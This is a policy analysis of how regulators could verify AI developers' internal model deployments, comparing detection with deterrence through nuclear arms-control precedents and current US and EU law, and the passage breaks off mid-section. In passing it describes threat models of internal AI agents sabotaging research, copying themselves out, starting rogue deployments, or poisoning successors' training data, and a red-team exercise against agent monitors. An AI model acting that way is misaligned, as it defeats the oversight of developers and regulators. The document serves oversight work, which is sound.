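# Detection versus deterrence in verifying AI developers' internal deployments

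## Internal deployment and the two ways to keep companies honest about it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do research, whether or not the company ever releases the model. The leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use their strongest models internally first, and sometimes only internally. Until a model is released, outsiders depend on the company for nearly everything they know about it, including that it exists.

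A government can oversee internal deployment in two ways. It can try to find out for itself which models a company runs and what they do. Or it can make senior executives sign statements of the facts, punish false statements, and audit companies occasionally so that liars risk being caught. The second way is cheaper and less intrusive. The main question for anyone designing or judging such a regime is whether the second way can replace the first, and for which facts.

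### What companies do with models before release

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, count a system only if the developer makes it available exclusively within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" because a model that customers can buy may also be rewriting the developer's training code. They instead count any model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development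 or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems on which training runs.

Charnock and colleagues are right about exclusivity, since releasing a model publicly doesn't change what it can do inside the company. But concealment is a harder problem when a model is never released, because everybody knows that a public product exists.

Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface, with content filters and training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. According to Kwon and Casper, the company's own staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor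 and debug the training run for Codex releases. Kwon and Casper also mention an internal use outside research, the analysis of user behaviour with full access to personal data.

Companies have several motives for holding a model back. They need time to test it, and they gain from keeping it to themselves. Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a developer whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell the same help to its rivals. By late 2026, safety had also become a reason. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are unnamed, so their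 account of the models is hard to check. Anthropic's spokesperson said on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* why a safety test just before public release comes too late to prevent some harms. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model that pursues goals its makers did not intend could also sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines while the company is still using it privately.

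Claude Mythos Preview followed this sequence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs that it might damage internal infrastructure, then opened it to staff on 24 February 2026. The card is dated 7 April, 42 days later. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues also say that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, and they describe weeks or months of internal use as the usual pattern. In April, Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

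Nothing here suggests concealment, but the 24 February date is public because Anthropic chose to print it. A less forthcoming company could have published the same card without the date, and readers would have had no reason to notice the omission.

### Why regulators cannot draw up their own list

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it even if the company doesn't want them to. Users complain about faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors make comparisons. An internal model has no customers, public interface or release date, so none of this happens. Kwon and Casper conclude that "regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist", let alone what those systems can do or what the company uses them for.

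They add that the gap tends to perpetuate itself. An authority normally establishes that an activity falls under its rules before demanding documents. For an internal model, that depends on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and whether anybody is using it, which are facts the authority cannot demand until it has established that the rules apply. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let officials ask developers for code, training data and the model itself, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. A company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would bring it to light.

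State law has narrowed the gap a little, since California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the phrase in its title to the California law, under which companies disclose and government bodies check. The checking is weaker than the disclosure, because Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either statute for testing whether a summary matches what happens inside the company.

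Their claim that internal deployment gives off no signals is a little too strong. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the developer xAI's internal models. Nobody could have worked out that number from xAI's public products. Mills lists mathematical proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI produced with unreleased models, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that unreleased models were responsible for. But such signals emerge through accidents or because the company wants credit, and a regulator cannot build an inventory from either.

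Outsiders have had their best look at internal deployments by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the organisation access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw step-by-step reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. Each company could redact details about itself, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the non-public information for the report. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Outsiders learned about four cooperative companies, but a company with a model to hide would have left without the public knowing it had taken part.

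### Detection, deterrence and the link between them

Detection is oversight that works by finding violations. For example, an inspector might compare a company's computing records with its list of declared models and find a model missing from the list. Deterrence is oversight that works by making the expected penalties for a violation outweigh the gains. It usually relies on executive certification, a signed statement by named senior officers that a report is true and that they have checked the systems behind it. The main precedent is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the accuracy of their companies' financial reports.

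Deterrence requires some detection. A company tempted to lie weighs the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. For a company that does the multiplication, a $100 million fine with a one-in-fifty chance of being caught is equivalent to a certain loss of $2 million. If there is no chance of being caught, the expected penalty is zero, however large the fine. Kwon and Casper consider fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their systems, but they concede that every such measure requires somebody to learn of the violation. They put much of their hope in whistleblowers, because insiders may be the only reliable source.

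Still, deterrence can work with far fewer and later discoveries than timely detection, which means finding a hidden model early enough to prevent or limit the harm. Suppose a regulator catches one hidden model in five, on average two years after the event. That would do little to stop harm directly, but it may deter companies if the penalty is large enough, because executives must decide whether to hide a model before they know whether it will be caught.

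The literature disagrees about how strong the threat needs to be. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because Californian law makes them publish their safety procedures, which creates a written record that regulators can later hold against them. Kwon and Casper regard the competitive advantage from internal use as too valuable for companies to forgo, and expect them to act to protect it. Neither paper measures the incentive. But the written record hurts a company only if someone later shows it to be false, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to confirm without access to the models and the surrounding infrastructure. The record is also a better deterrent against false descriptions than against omissions. If a company never mentions a model, the record may contain no false statement unless the company has also certified that its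 list of models is complete.

### Three failures that need different remedies

The discussion so far has assumed that a company knows the truth and hides it. A regulator can also end up with a false picture in two other ways, and a remedy for one of the three may not address the others.

In deliberate concealment, a company runs an internal model without declaring it, and the people responsible know they have a duty to declare it. A penalty can deter them if there is a real chance of discovery. If it doesn't, the regulator has to find the model. Better record-keeping inside the company will not help, because the company already knows about the model. The duty also has to be clear enough for someone to break it knowingly. Both state laws refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, and Kwon and Casper note that neither defines the word. A company could leave a model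 off its list and maintain, perhaps sincerely, that the model was still an experiment.

A misleading description differs from concealment because the regulator knows that the model exists but is wrong about what it does or how dangerous it is. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. A company might report "coding assistance" when the model is launching training runs with nobody watching. This is easier to correct than concealment because an evaluator can test the model, read the logs and question the staff who work with it. Sometimes the description was accurate when the company wrote it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company judged each change too small to report.

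A company may also not know what its own systems are doing, so an officer could sign a false statement that no undeclared system was running while believing it to be true. Different teams can adapt one approved model into many variants. Charnock and colleagues count "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internal models among the initial costs of reporting, which suggests that they do not expect every developer to have a complete list ready. Anthropic discovered some problems in its own safety processes only after it had begun using Mythos Preview internally. In its pilot, METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the internal agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust against security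 measures.

A penalty for lying does not deter someone who makes a false statement unknowingly. Preventing such statements takes internal controls, a company's procedures for making sure that its records are accurate and that important facts reach those who sign. Badly designed penalties can make ignorance worse, because an executive is safer not asking if the law punishes only knowing falsehood. Charnock and colleagues report METR's related concern that pressure to disclose may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. These risks are a good reason for a certification to cover how the company checked the facts as well as the facts themselves.

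### A developer with an undeclared model

To compare the remedies, suppose a developer has trained a model that is better at AI research than any model it has declared. The law requires the company to declare such a model when internal use begins, and to report on internal use every quarter. The senior managers know this but decide to say nothing. For 120 days, the company's researchers use the model to design experiments, write training code and analyse results for its successor, with no accident or leak.

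The period is nearly three times as long as the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card. It is also longer than a quarter, so at least one quarterly report, and possibly two, falls due while the model is in use. By day 120 the company has therefore filed at least one dated report that omits the model, rather than just staying silent about it, and under a certification regime an officer has signed that report.

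With slightly different facts, the case would be one of the other failures. If the company had declared the model but called it a coding assistant, the regulator would need to correct a misleading description. If a research team had built the model as a variant of an approved one and told nobody in management, the officer who signed would not have known about it.

In this case, detection is fully effective only if someone finds the model within the 120 days, and the earlier the better. Deterrence has to work before day 1, when the managers consider whether a former employee or an auditor might expose them in a year or two, and whether exposure would hurt them more than four months of faster research would help. If they go ahead and are discovered after day 120, the state can still fine the company and prosecute the officers, but the successor model will already contain whatever the hidden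 one contributed to it.

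## Deciding which facts must be discovered in time

In the example above, a regulator that learns of the hidden model only on day 300 is too late to stop any of its use. Suppose instead that the company had declared the model but overstated how many of the model's code changes staff had reviewed, and the regulator learns this on day 300. The regulator can still order a fresh review of the old changes and stricter checks on new ones, so the delay may have done little harm.

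Designers of a verification regime first have to decide, for each fact that companies must report, whether learning it late would still be useful. Certification and the threat of an audit may be enough for facts that would be. For the rest, the regime must give someone the means to discover them in time. Arms control negotiators faced the same decision decades ago, and some of their answers suit AI better than others.

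### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes are not secretly turning their uranium or plutonium into bombs. Its inspections follow a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 28 gives the inspections two objectives, "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". In this wording, states are deterred by the chance that inspectors will catch them early, so deterrence relies on the same inspections as detection.

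To apply paragraph 28, the agency had to put numbers on "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a state could make one bomb from. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which needs more work before it is usable in a weapon, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

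The time limit follows from similar reasoning. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains that the IAEA asks whether it can detect the loss of a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. If a state would need three weeks, inspections every three months are too infrequent, however thorough. The agency treats the probability of detection as a separate technical objective, since inspectors who arrive in time may still miss the loss.

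Some lesser-known parts of the agreement are just as useful for internal deployment. Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", and the IAEA points out that inspectors therefore don't have to show that missing material went into a weapon. Paragraph 19 lets the agency's governing board act when inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state that can't account for its material can face action even if nobody knows where the material went. An AI regulator with the same powers could act when a company failed to explain an undeclared model or a block of computing time, without having to prove what the company did with it.

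Neither of the agency's numbers has an agreed equivalent in AI. The nearest thing to the time needed to make a bomb is the time between a model's first internal use and an irreversible harm, which varies with the harm. A thief could copy a model on its first day, whereas a research advantage builds up over weeks or months. A period of private use as long as Mythos Preview's 42 days could fall entirely between two quarterly reports. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, whichever is sooner. That would close the gap between reports for an honest company, but they concede that reporting on changes relies on developers to monitor themselves.

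A significant quantity is even harder to define. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as in 1972. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, assumes that better algorithms may drastically increase what developers can do with a given amount of computing. If a regulator set a fixed threshold in computing power, the models that fell below it would become more dangerous each year.

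The IAEA's record also suggests that verifiers should avoid promising too much. Patrick Roberts writes that the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility, and that there is scant evidence that it has prevented a diversion in time. The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because a state that inspections have deterred leaves no evidence either. The IAEA describes the deterrent as relevant in very few cases, if any, since states join safeguards agreements voluntarily. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) says that many member states had come to care more about assurance that others were complying than about deterring them. Competing AI companies may want the same assurance about each other.

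### Nitze's test of effective verification

Paul Nitze led the American delegation when talks began on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. He then had to persuade the Senate that the Soviet Union could not cheat. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes Nitze's standard, which was that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

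Nitze's standard tolerates some undetected cheating. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a Washington Times report (Belcher, 1988), he told senators that no verification regime could rule out a few hidden missiles. He promised only that the Soviets would face great cost and risk in keeping a militarily significant secret force. He gave his reasons in a December 1987 speech, now in a declassified file under the title of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). The Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, and the missiles would have little military value without these activities. Inspections at any time and place might have offered more certainty, but the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American territory.

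This reasoning is less reassuring for AI. A hidden model is useful as soon as it runs. Tests of it look like ordinary computing, and the people who use it already work for the company. A developer does need many chips and staff to get a large research advantage from a model, so a big hidden deployment is riskier than a small one. But outsiders have no equivalent of a missile launch to observe. On the other hand, a government regulating its own companies doesn't have to offer them inspection rights in return, and it can demand records that a foreign power would never hand over.

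Discovery also came late under the INF Treaty. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered. Until then the United States had not known that any Eastern European country had them. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have 72 in total, none of which the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviet Union maintained that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. According to Hafemeister, American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

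The American government accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but it still concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security. The Soviets had destroyed 1,846 other missiles, and the German and Czechoslovak authorities were willing to destroy theirs. Late discovery was tolerable because the hidden missiles were few and could still be destroyed. An AI regulator could make the negotiators' mistake by asking a developer about the models it runs itself but not those a subsidiary or partner runs for it. The regulator would be worse off, though, because deleting a hidden model does not remove what it has already contributed to its successor.

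When the Senate considered the next major arms treaty in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's standard that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This requirement suits the small daily adjustments that worry Kwon and Casper. An auditor can safely learn of any one change months later, but to catch the accumulated change, the auditor should compare the current system with the version the company last described to the regulator, rather than with the previous day's version.

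### What has to follow a discovery

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators worried too much about finding violations and too little about what to do next. In the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters only those who expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), warning that even near-certain detection will not deter violators who believe they can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Brad Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

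Iklé distinguished responses that restore the earlier situation from responses that punish. If one country secretly builds forbidden weapons and the other only builds the same weapons on finding out, the cheat is no worse off than without a treaty, and better off if nobody notices. Iklé summarised the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". An AI company would have the same incentive to cheat if a regulator's only response to a hidden model were to make the company declare it and comply from then on. The company would keep whatever the model had added to its research. To deny it that benefit, as Nitze's standard requires, the regulator would have to restrict the model's successor as well, for instance by delaying the successor's use for as long as the hidden model had been running.

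Punishment also harms the punisher. Iklé wrote that countries must show they are ready to make a "double sacrifice", by paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race. A government that holds back a leading developer's best model may hurt public services and businesses that depend on the company, and help its foreign competitors. Iklé expected injured countries to hesitate when a response endangered policies that mattered more to them, and AI executives could reasonably expect governments to hesitate for the same reason. He also had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short", which is a reason to be cautious about relying on damage to a company's reputation as a punishment.

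Disputes over evidence can use up the time that early detection gains. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Brad Roberts adds that violations have become harder to define since 1961, when the question was simply whether a country had tested a nuclear weapon. In biology, treaties allow defensive work but forbid offensive work, and the two can look alike. Internal deployment is more like biology than nuclear testing, because a company can argue that a model was still an experiment and not yet in extensive use.

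Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153 offers a partial solution. It lets the agency's board require a state to take urgent and essential action without delay, even while dispute-settlement procedures are under way. An AI regulator would need a similar power to restrict a model while the company argues that it had no duty to declare it. Without that power, a regulator that finds a model on day 20 may still be unable to restrict it on day 120 because the dispute is unresolved.

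### Five facts about an internal model

The table applies the test to the facts a regulator is most likely to want. The deadlines are judgements based on how quickly each kind of harm could occur, because nobody has measured an AI equivalent of the time needed to make a bomb.

| Fact | Would late discovery still help? | When the regulator needs it | What to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Very little, if the model is powerful | Before internal use, or within days | Timely detection, with penalties in support |
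| How capable it is | Partly, because evaluators can test a saved copy | Before wide use for dangerous abilities; quarterly for the rest | Independent tests for dangerous abilities; certification for the rest |
| What the company uses it for | Often, but not if it has shaped a successor or weakened security | Before a sensitive new use; otherwise quarterly | Certification and logs that auditors can check |
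| What safeguards surround it | Yes for gaps that nobody has exploited | Before first use, then at regular intervals | Certification and practical tests |
| How much computing it takes | Yes, if the records survive | Quarterly; much sooner if used to find hidden models | Certification and audits of the records |

The strictest deadline is for discovering that a model exists, because a regulator can't ask about the other four facts until it knows this. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal deployments were active at once, but gave this lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. A regulator does learn more from those questions when a company reports honestly, but if the worry is concealment, the number of models should come first. But the deadline need not apply to every variant. The accidental leak at xAI exposed at least 52 internal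 models, and a regulator that demanded immediate notice of each would probably learn little from most of the notices. INFCIRC/153 similarly exempts uranium mining and ore processing, which are many steps away from a bomb.

A model's capabilities are easier to establish late because evaluators can test the model long after its first use if the company has kept a copy. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores after major updates or every 90 days, and disclose any step change in abilities such as offensive hacking. Verifiers can generally check the scores later, but they need to learn of a sudden gain in hacking ability right away because staff or the model itself could misuse it immediately.

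How soon an auditor needs to know what a model is being used for depends largely on whether anyone can undo the work. If a model has written ordinary software, engineers can review the code later. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could poison the training data for its successors or insert exploitable flaws into code. By the time an auditor discovers that a model has been generating training data, another model may have been trained on the data. A company should therefore give notice before it assigns a model to training or security work, even if it reports routine tasks only once a quarter.

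Safeguards raise a different problem, since a company may honestly certify protections that don't work. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could presumably fix them, so discovering them late was much better than never discovering them. But a penalty for lying would not have revealed them, because nobody had lied. An officer can usefully certify that the company ran specific tests on its safeguards before first use, and outsiders can then repeat some of those tests.

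Computing use is the only fact in the table that matters mainly as evidence of another fact. A regulator loses little by learning in June how many chips a declared model occupied in March. But if the figures are its only clue to an undeclared model, it needs them as early as it needs to know that the model exists. IAEA inspectors similarly count the material needed for bombs, rather than just searching for the bombs. Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on computing in each other's data centres, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Charnock and colleagues worry that if public figures showed a company shifting computing towards internal use, competitors would speed up their own research. This is a reason to send the detailed figures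 to the regulator in confidence.

### The case for relying on deterrence

Charnock and colleagues claim that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published safety procedures create a written record. They also cite a finding by Vinten and colleagues that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If this is right, verifiers could establish most of the facts in the table with occasional audits and a credible penalty, without constant monitoring.

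The light burden of honest reporting under current law supports their view. Because the quarterly summaries in California and New York are confidential, a developer can comply without telling its rivals anything. It doesn't have to stop work on its model either, so it has little to gain by hiding the model and risking a scandal. A stricter law would give it more reason to hide. If declaring a model meant a month of outside testing before staff could use it, hiding the model would save the company a month. A regime that demands more of companies that declare their models therefore has to put more effort into finding those that don't.

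Charnock and colleagues describe several reasons to mislead. A developer may be embarrassed by weak safeguards or by how little its staff supervise a model, and confidential reporting doesn't stop the regulator from objecting. They also say that frequent reporting could tempt companies to rush or to report improperly. They call the incentives to mislead weak without weighing these pressures against the written record.

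Competition between companies weakens the argument further. Suppose two developers would both rather declare their models and accept a month of testing than work in an industry where everyone hides them. If either suspects the other of hiding a model, declaring its own could put it a month behind. Harack and colleagues compare agreements without verification to this kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. A large enough penalty might still persuade developers to declare their models, but in a race it may arrive only after a company that hid one has benefited from its lead.

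A penalty also does little to reassure competitors. A company cannot tell whether fear of prosecution has kept a rival honest, but it could learn that inspectors had examined the rival's systems and found no violations. For this reason, Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a level playing field needs robust evidence of compliance, so that no firm can gain an advantage by secretly breaking the rules. Timely detection can therefore reduce the temptation to cheat among companies that would prefer to comply.

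Competition may also help deterrence by making eventual exposure more likely, since rivals hire each other's staff and have good reason to report a competitor who cheats. But if an employee changes jobs a year after the violation, their information comes too late to stop the model from being used in the meantime, though it can still support a prosecution.

### Harms that a penalty cannot repair

The main argument against relying on deterrence is that some harms are irreversible, so a fine cannot repair them. Harack mentions a permanent loss of human control as a possible danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, but adds that nobody knows how likely this is. Less speculatively, nobody can recall a stolen model once the thief has made copies, and a company may be unable to find everything that a flawed model passed on to its successor.

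But deterrence is meant to prevent harm, not repair it. A law against murder does not bring back the victim, yet it may prevent other murders. Deterrence does need to fail less often when the harm is irreversible. If it keeps nineteen companies out of twenty honest about their accounts, investors may recover some of their losses from the twentieth. If the twentieth company causes a harm that nobody can reverse, the honesty of the other nineteen does not make up for it.

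Penalties for harm are an especially weak deterrent here. Executives who hide a powerful model probably believe it is safe, so they don't expect to be punished for a disaster. If they did expect a disaster, a fine would add little to the reasons they already had to avoid it. Lawmakers should therefore punish the failure to declare a model, whether or not harm follows, because executives know when they are concealing a model even if they misjudge its danger.

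The argument for detection also has a weakness, because some harms may happen too fast for any outside search to prevent. If a model could copy itself to other machines on its first day, an inspector who discovered the model in the second week would be too late. Only a check before first use would come in time, and a company that hides the model from the regulator can skip that check. A regime still has to rely on deterrence and the company's own security against such harms.

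More intrusive searches also create security risks. A War on the Rocks article on monitoring between the United States and China points out that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A regulator that copied every experiment to find one hidden model would itself become an attractive target for thieves.

Outside detection is most useful against harms that take weeks or months to develop, such as a growing research lead or a successor trained on bad data. In the 120-day example, a regulator that found the model on day 30 could still prevent three-quarters of its use if it had the power to suspend the model immediately.

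## What existing laws require companies to say, and what they punish

A regulator would need legal authority to suspend the hidden model on day 30, and it would have to show which duty the company had broken to punish it afterwards. As of December 2026, the relevant laws come mainly from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. At the federal level, the United States has a detailed bill and a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House.

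These measures mostly require developers to describe how they manage risk. Neither California's law nor the federal bill requires a complete list of the models in internal use.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have stricter duties, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

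These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must cover extensive internal use as well as public release, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A company that violates its published framework breaks the law.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. It can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the Office in writing. Because the duty applies to assessments rather than models, a developer that never assessed its hidden model could argue that it had nothing to summarise. It would probably have broken its framework, but the state would have to discover the model to show this.

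SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies to any kind of document, so it covers the quarterly summaries. A summary that describes the minor risks of declared models and omits a much more dangerous model could be misleading even if every sentence is true. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who avoided asking about undeclared models might struggle to use that exemption.

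A violation costs up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure. The state now receives only confidential summaries of these assessments, so employees who know about a hidden model may never see the summary that omits it.

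SB 53 does not require an officer to vouch for the summary by signing it. If the summary is false, the company pays the penalty.

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 largely as a way to gather evidence. They argue that regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave society vulnerable, so the law makes companies produce information that can guide later legislation. They call it a critical first step and think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. If the law's purpose is to gather evidence, an undiscovered omission also misleads the legislators who write later laws.

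### New York, Illinois and California's new auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure could matter for concealment, because a company that hides a model for a year may omit it from four summaries. A court would have to decide whether the second omission counts as a later violation if nobody had discovered the first.

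Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach and adds independent audits, though only from 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's summaries with its internal records, which California officials have no routine way of doing.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, became law, although sources conflict on this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the legislature's record, shows that the Secretary of State entered it in the statutes on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179. The law creates a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Early drafts would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits, but no such protection appears in the record's summary of the final version. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up the system.

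SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the same of AB 1405, a companion law that requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and keep their reports for ten years, and prohibits them from evaluating their own earlier work. However, an audit may reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm.

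On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of these deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. For now, California regulates who may audit developers but doesn't require any developer to be audited, so a company that wants to hide a model can decline an audit.

### Whether EU law covers models that are never released

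The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring companies to declare their models. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the criterion for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's information requests. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

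However, lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model that never leaves the company. The question became more pressing after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

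The narrower reading of the EU AI Act starts from the rule that a provider's duties apply when it places a model on the market. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally if it meets both conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

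Apollo Research argues for a wider reading. Frontier companies nearly always build the models they use internally into systems with tools and permissions, such as a coding agent that can change the company's software. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. A provider can put a system into service for its own use. The summary of Apollo Research's legal memorandum lists four interpretations that could bring internal deployment within the Act. The first requires the company to use the system in the EU, so it would not cover a model used only in California.

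The Commission's guidelines support part of this view. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A model that keeps a chatbot running for European customers probably qualifies. A model that analyses users' personal data might also qualify, because this could affect their rights. A model that designs experiments for its successor is a harder case, because the successor may become a product but the company could serve today's customers without it. The 120-day example is similar, and the company could reasonably argue that it owed the Commission no notice. The recital and the guidelines cannot settle the question, because recitals are not binding and the Court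 of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The Code of Practice, which explains how providers can comply with the Act, does not settle it either. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Code, while Meta has declined. Kodama and Chen report that signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators may receive versions with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release, but that timing cannot be applied to a model that is never released.

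Signatories must also report serious incidents, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

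Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee them. Section 4 would require large developers to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer could follow a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, which is stricter than California's rule.

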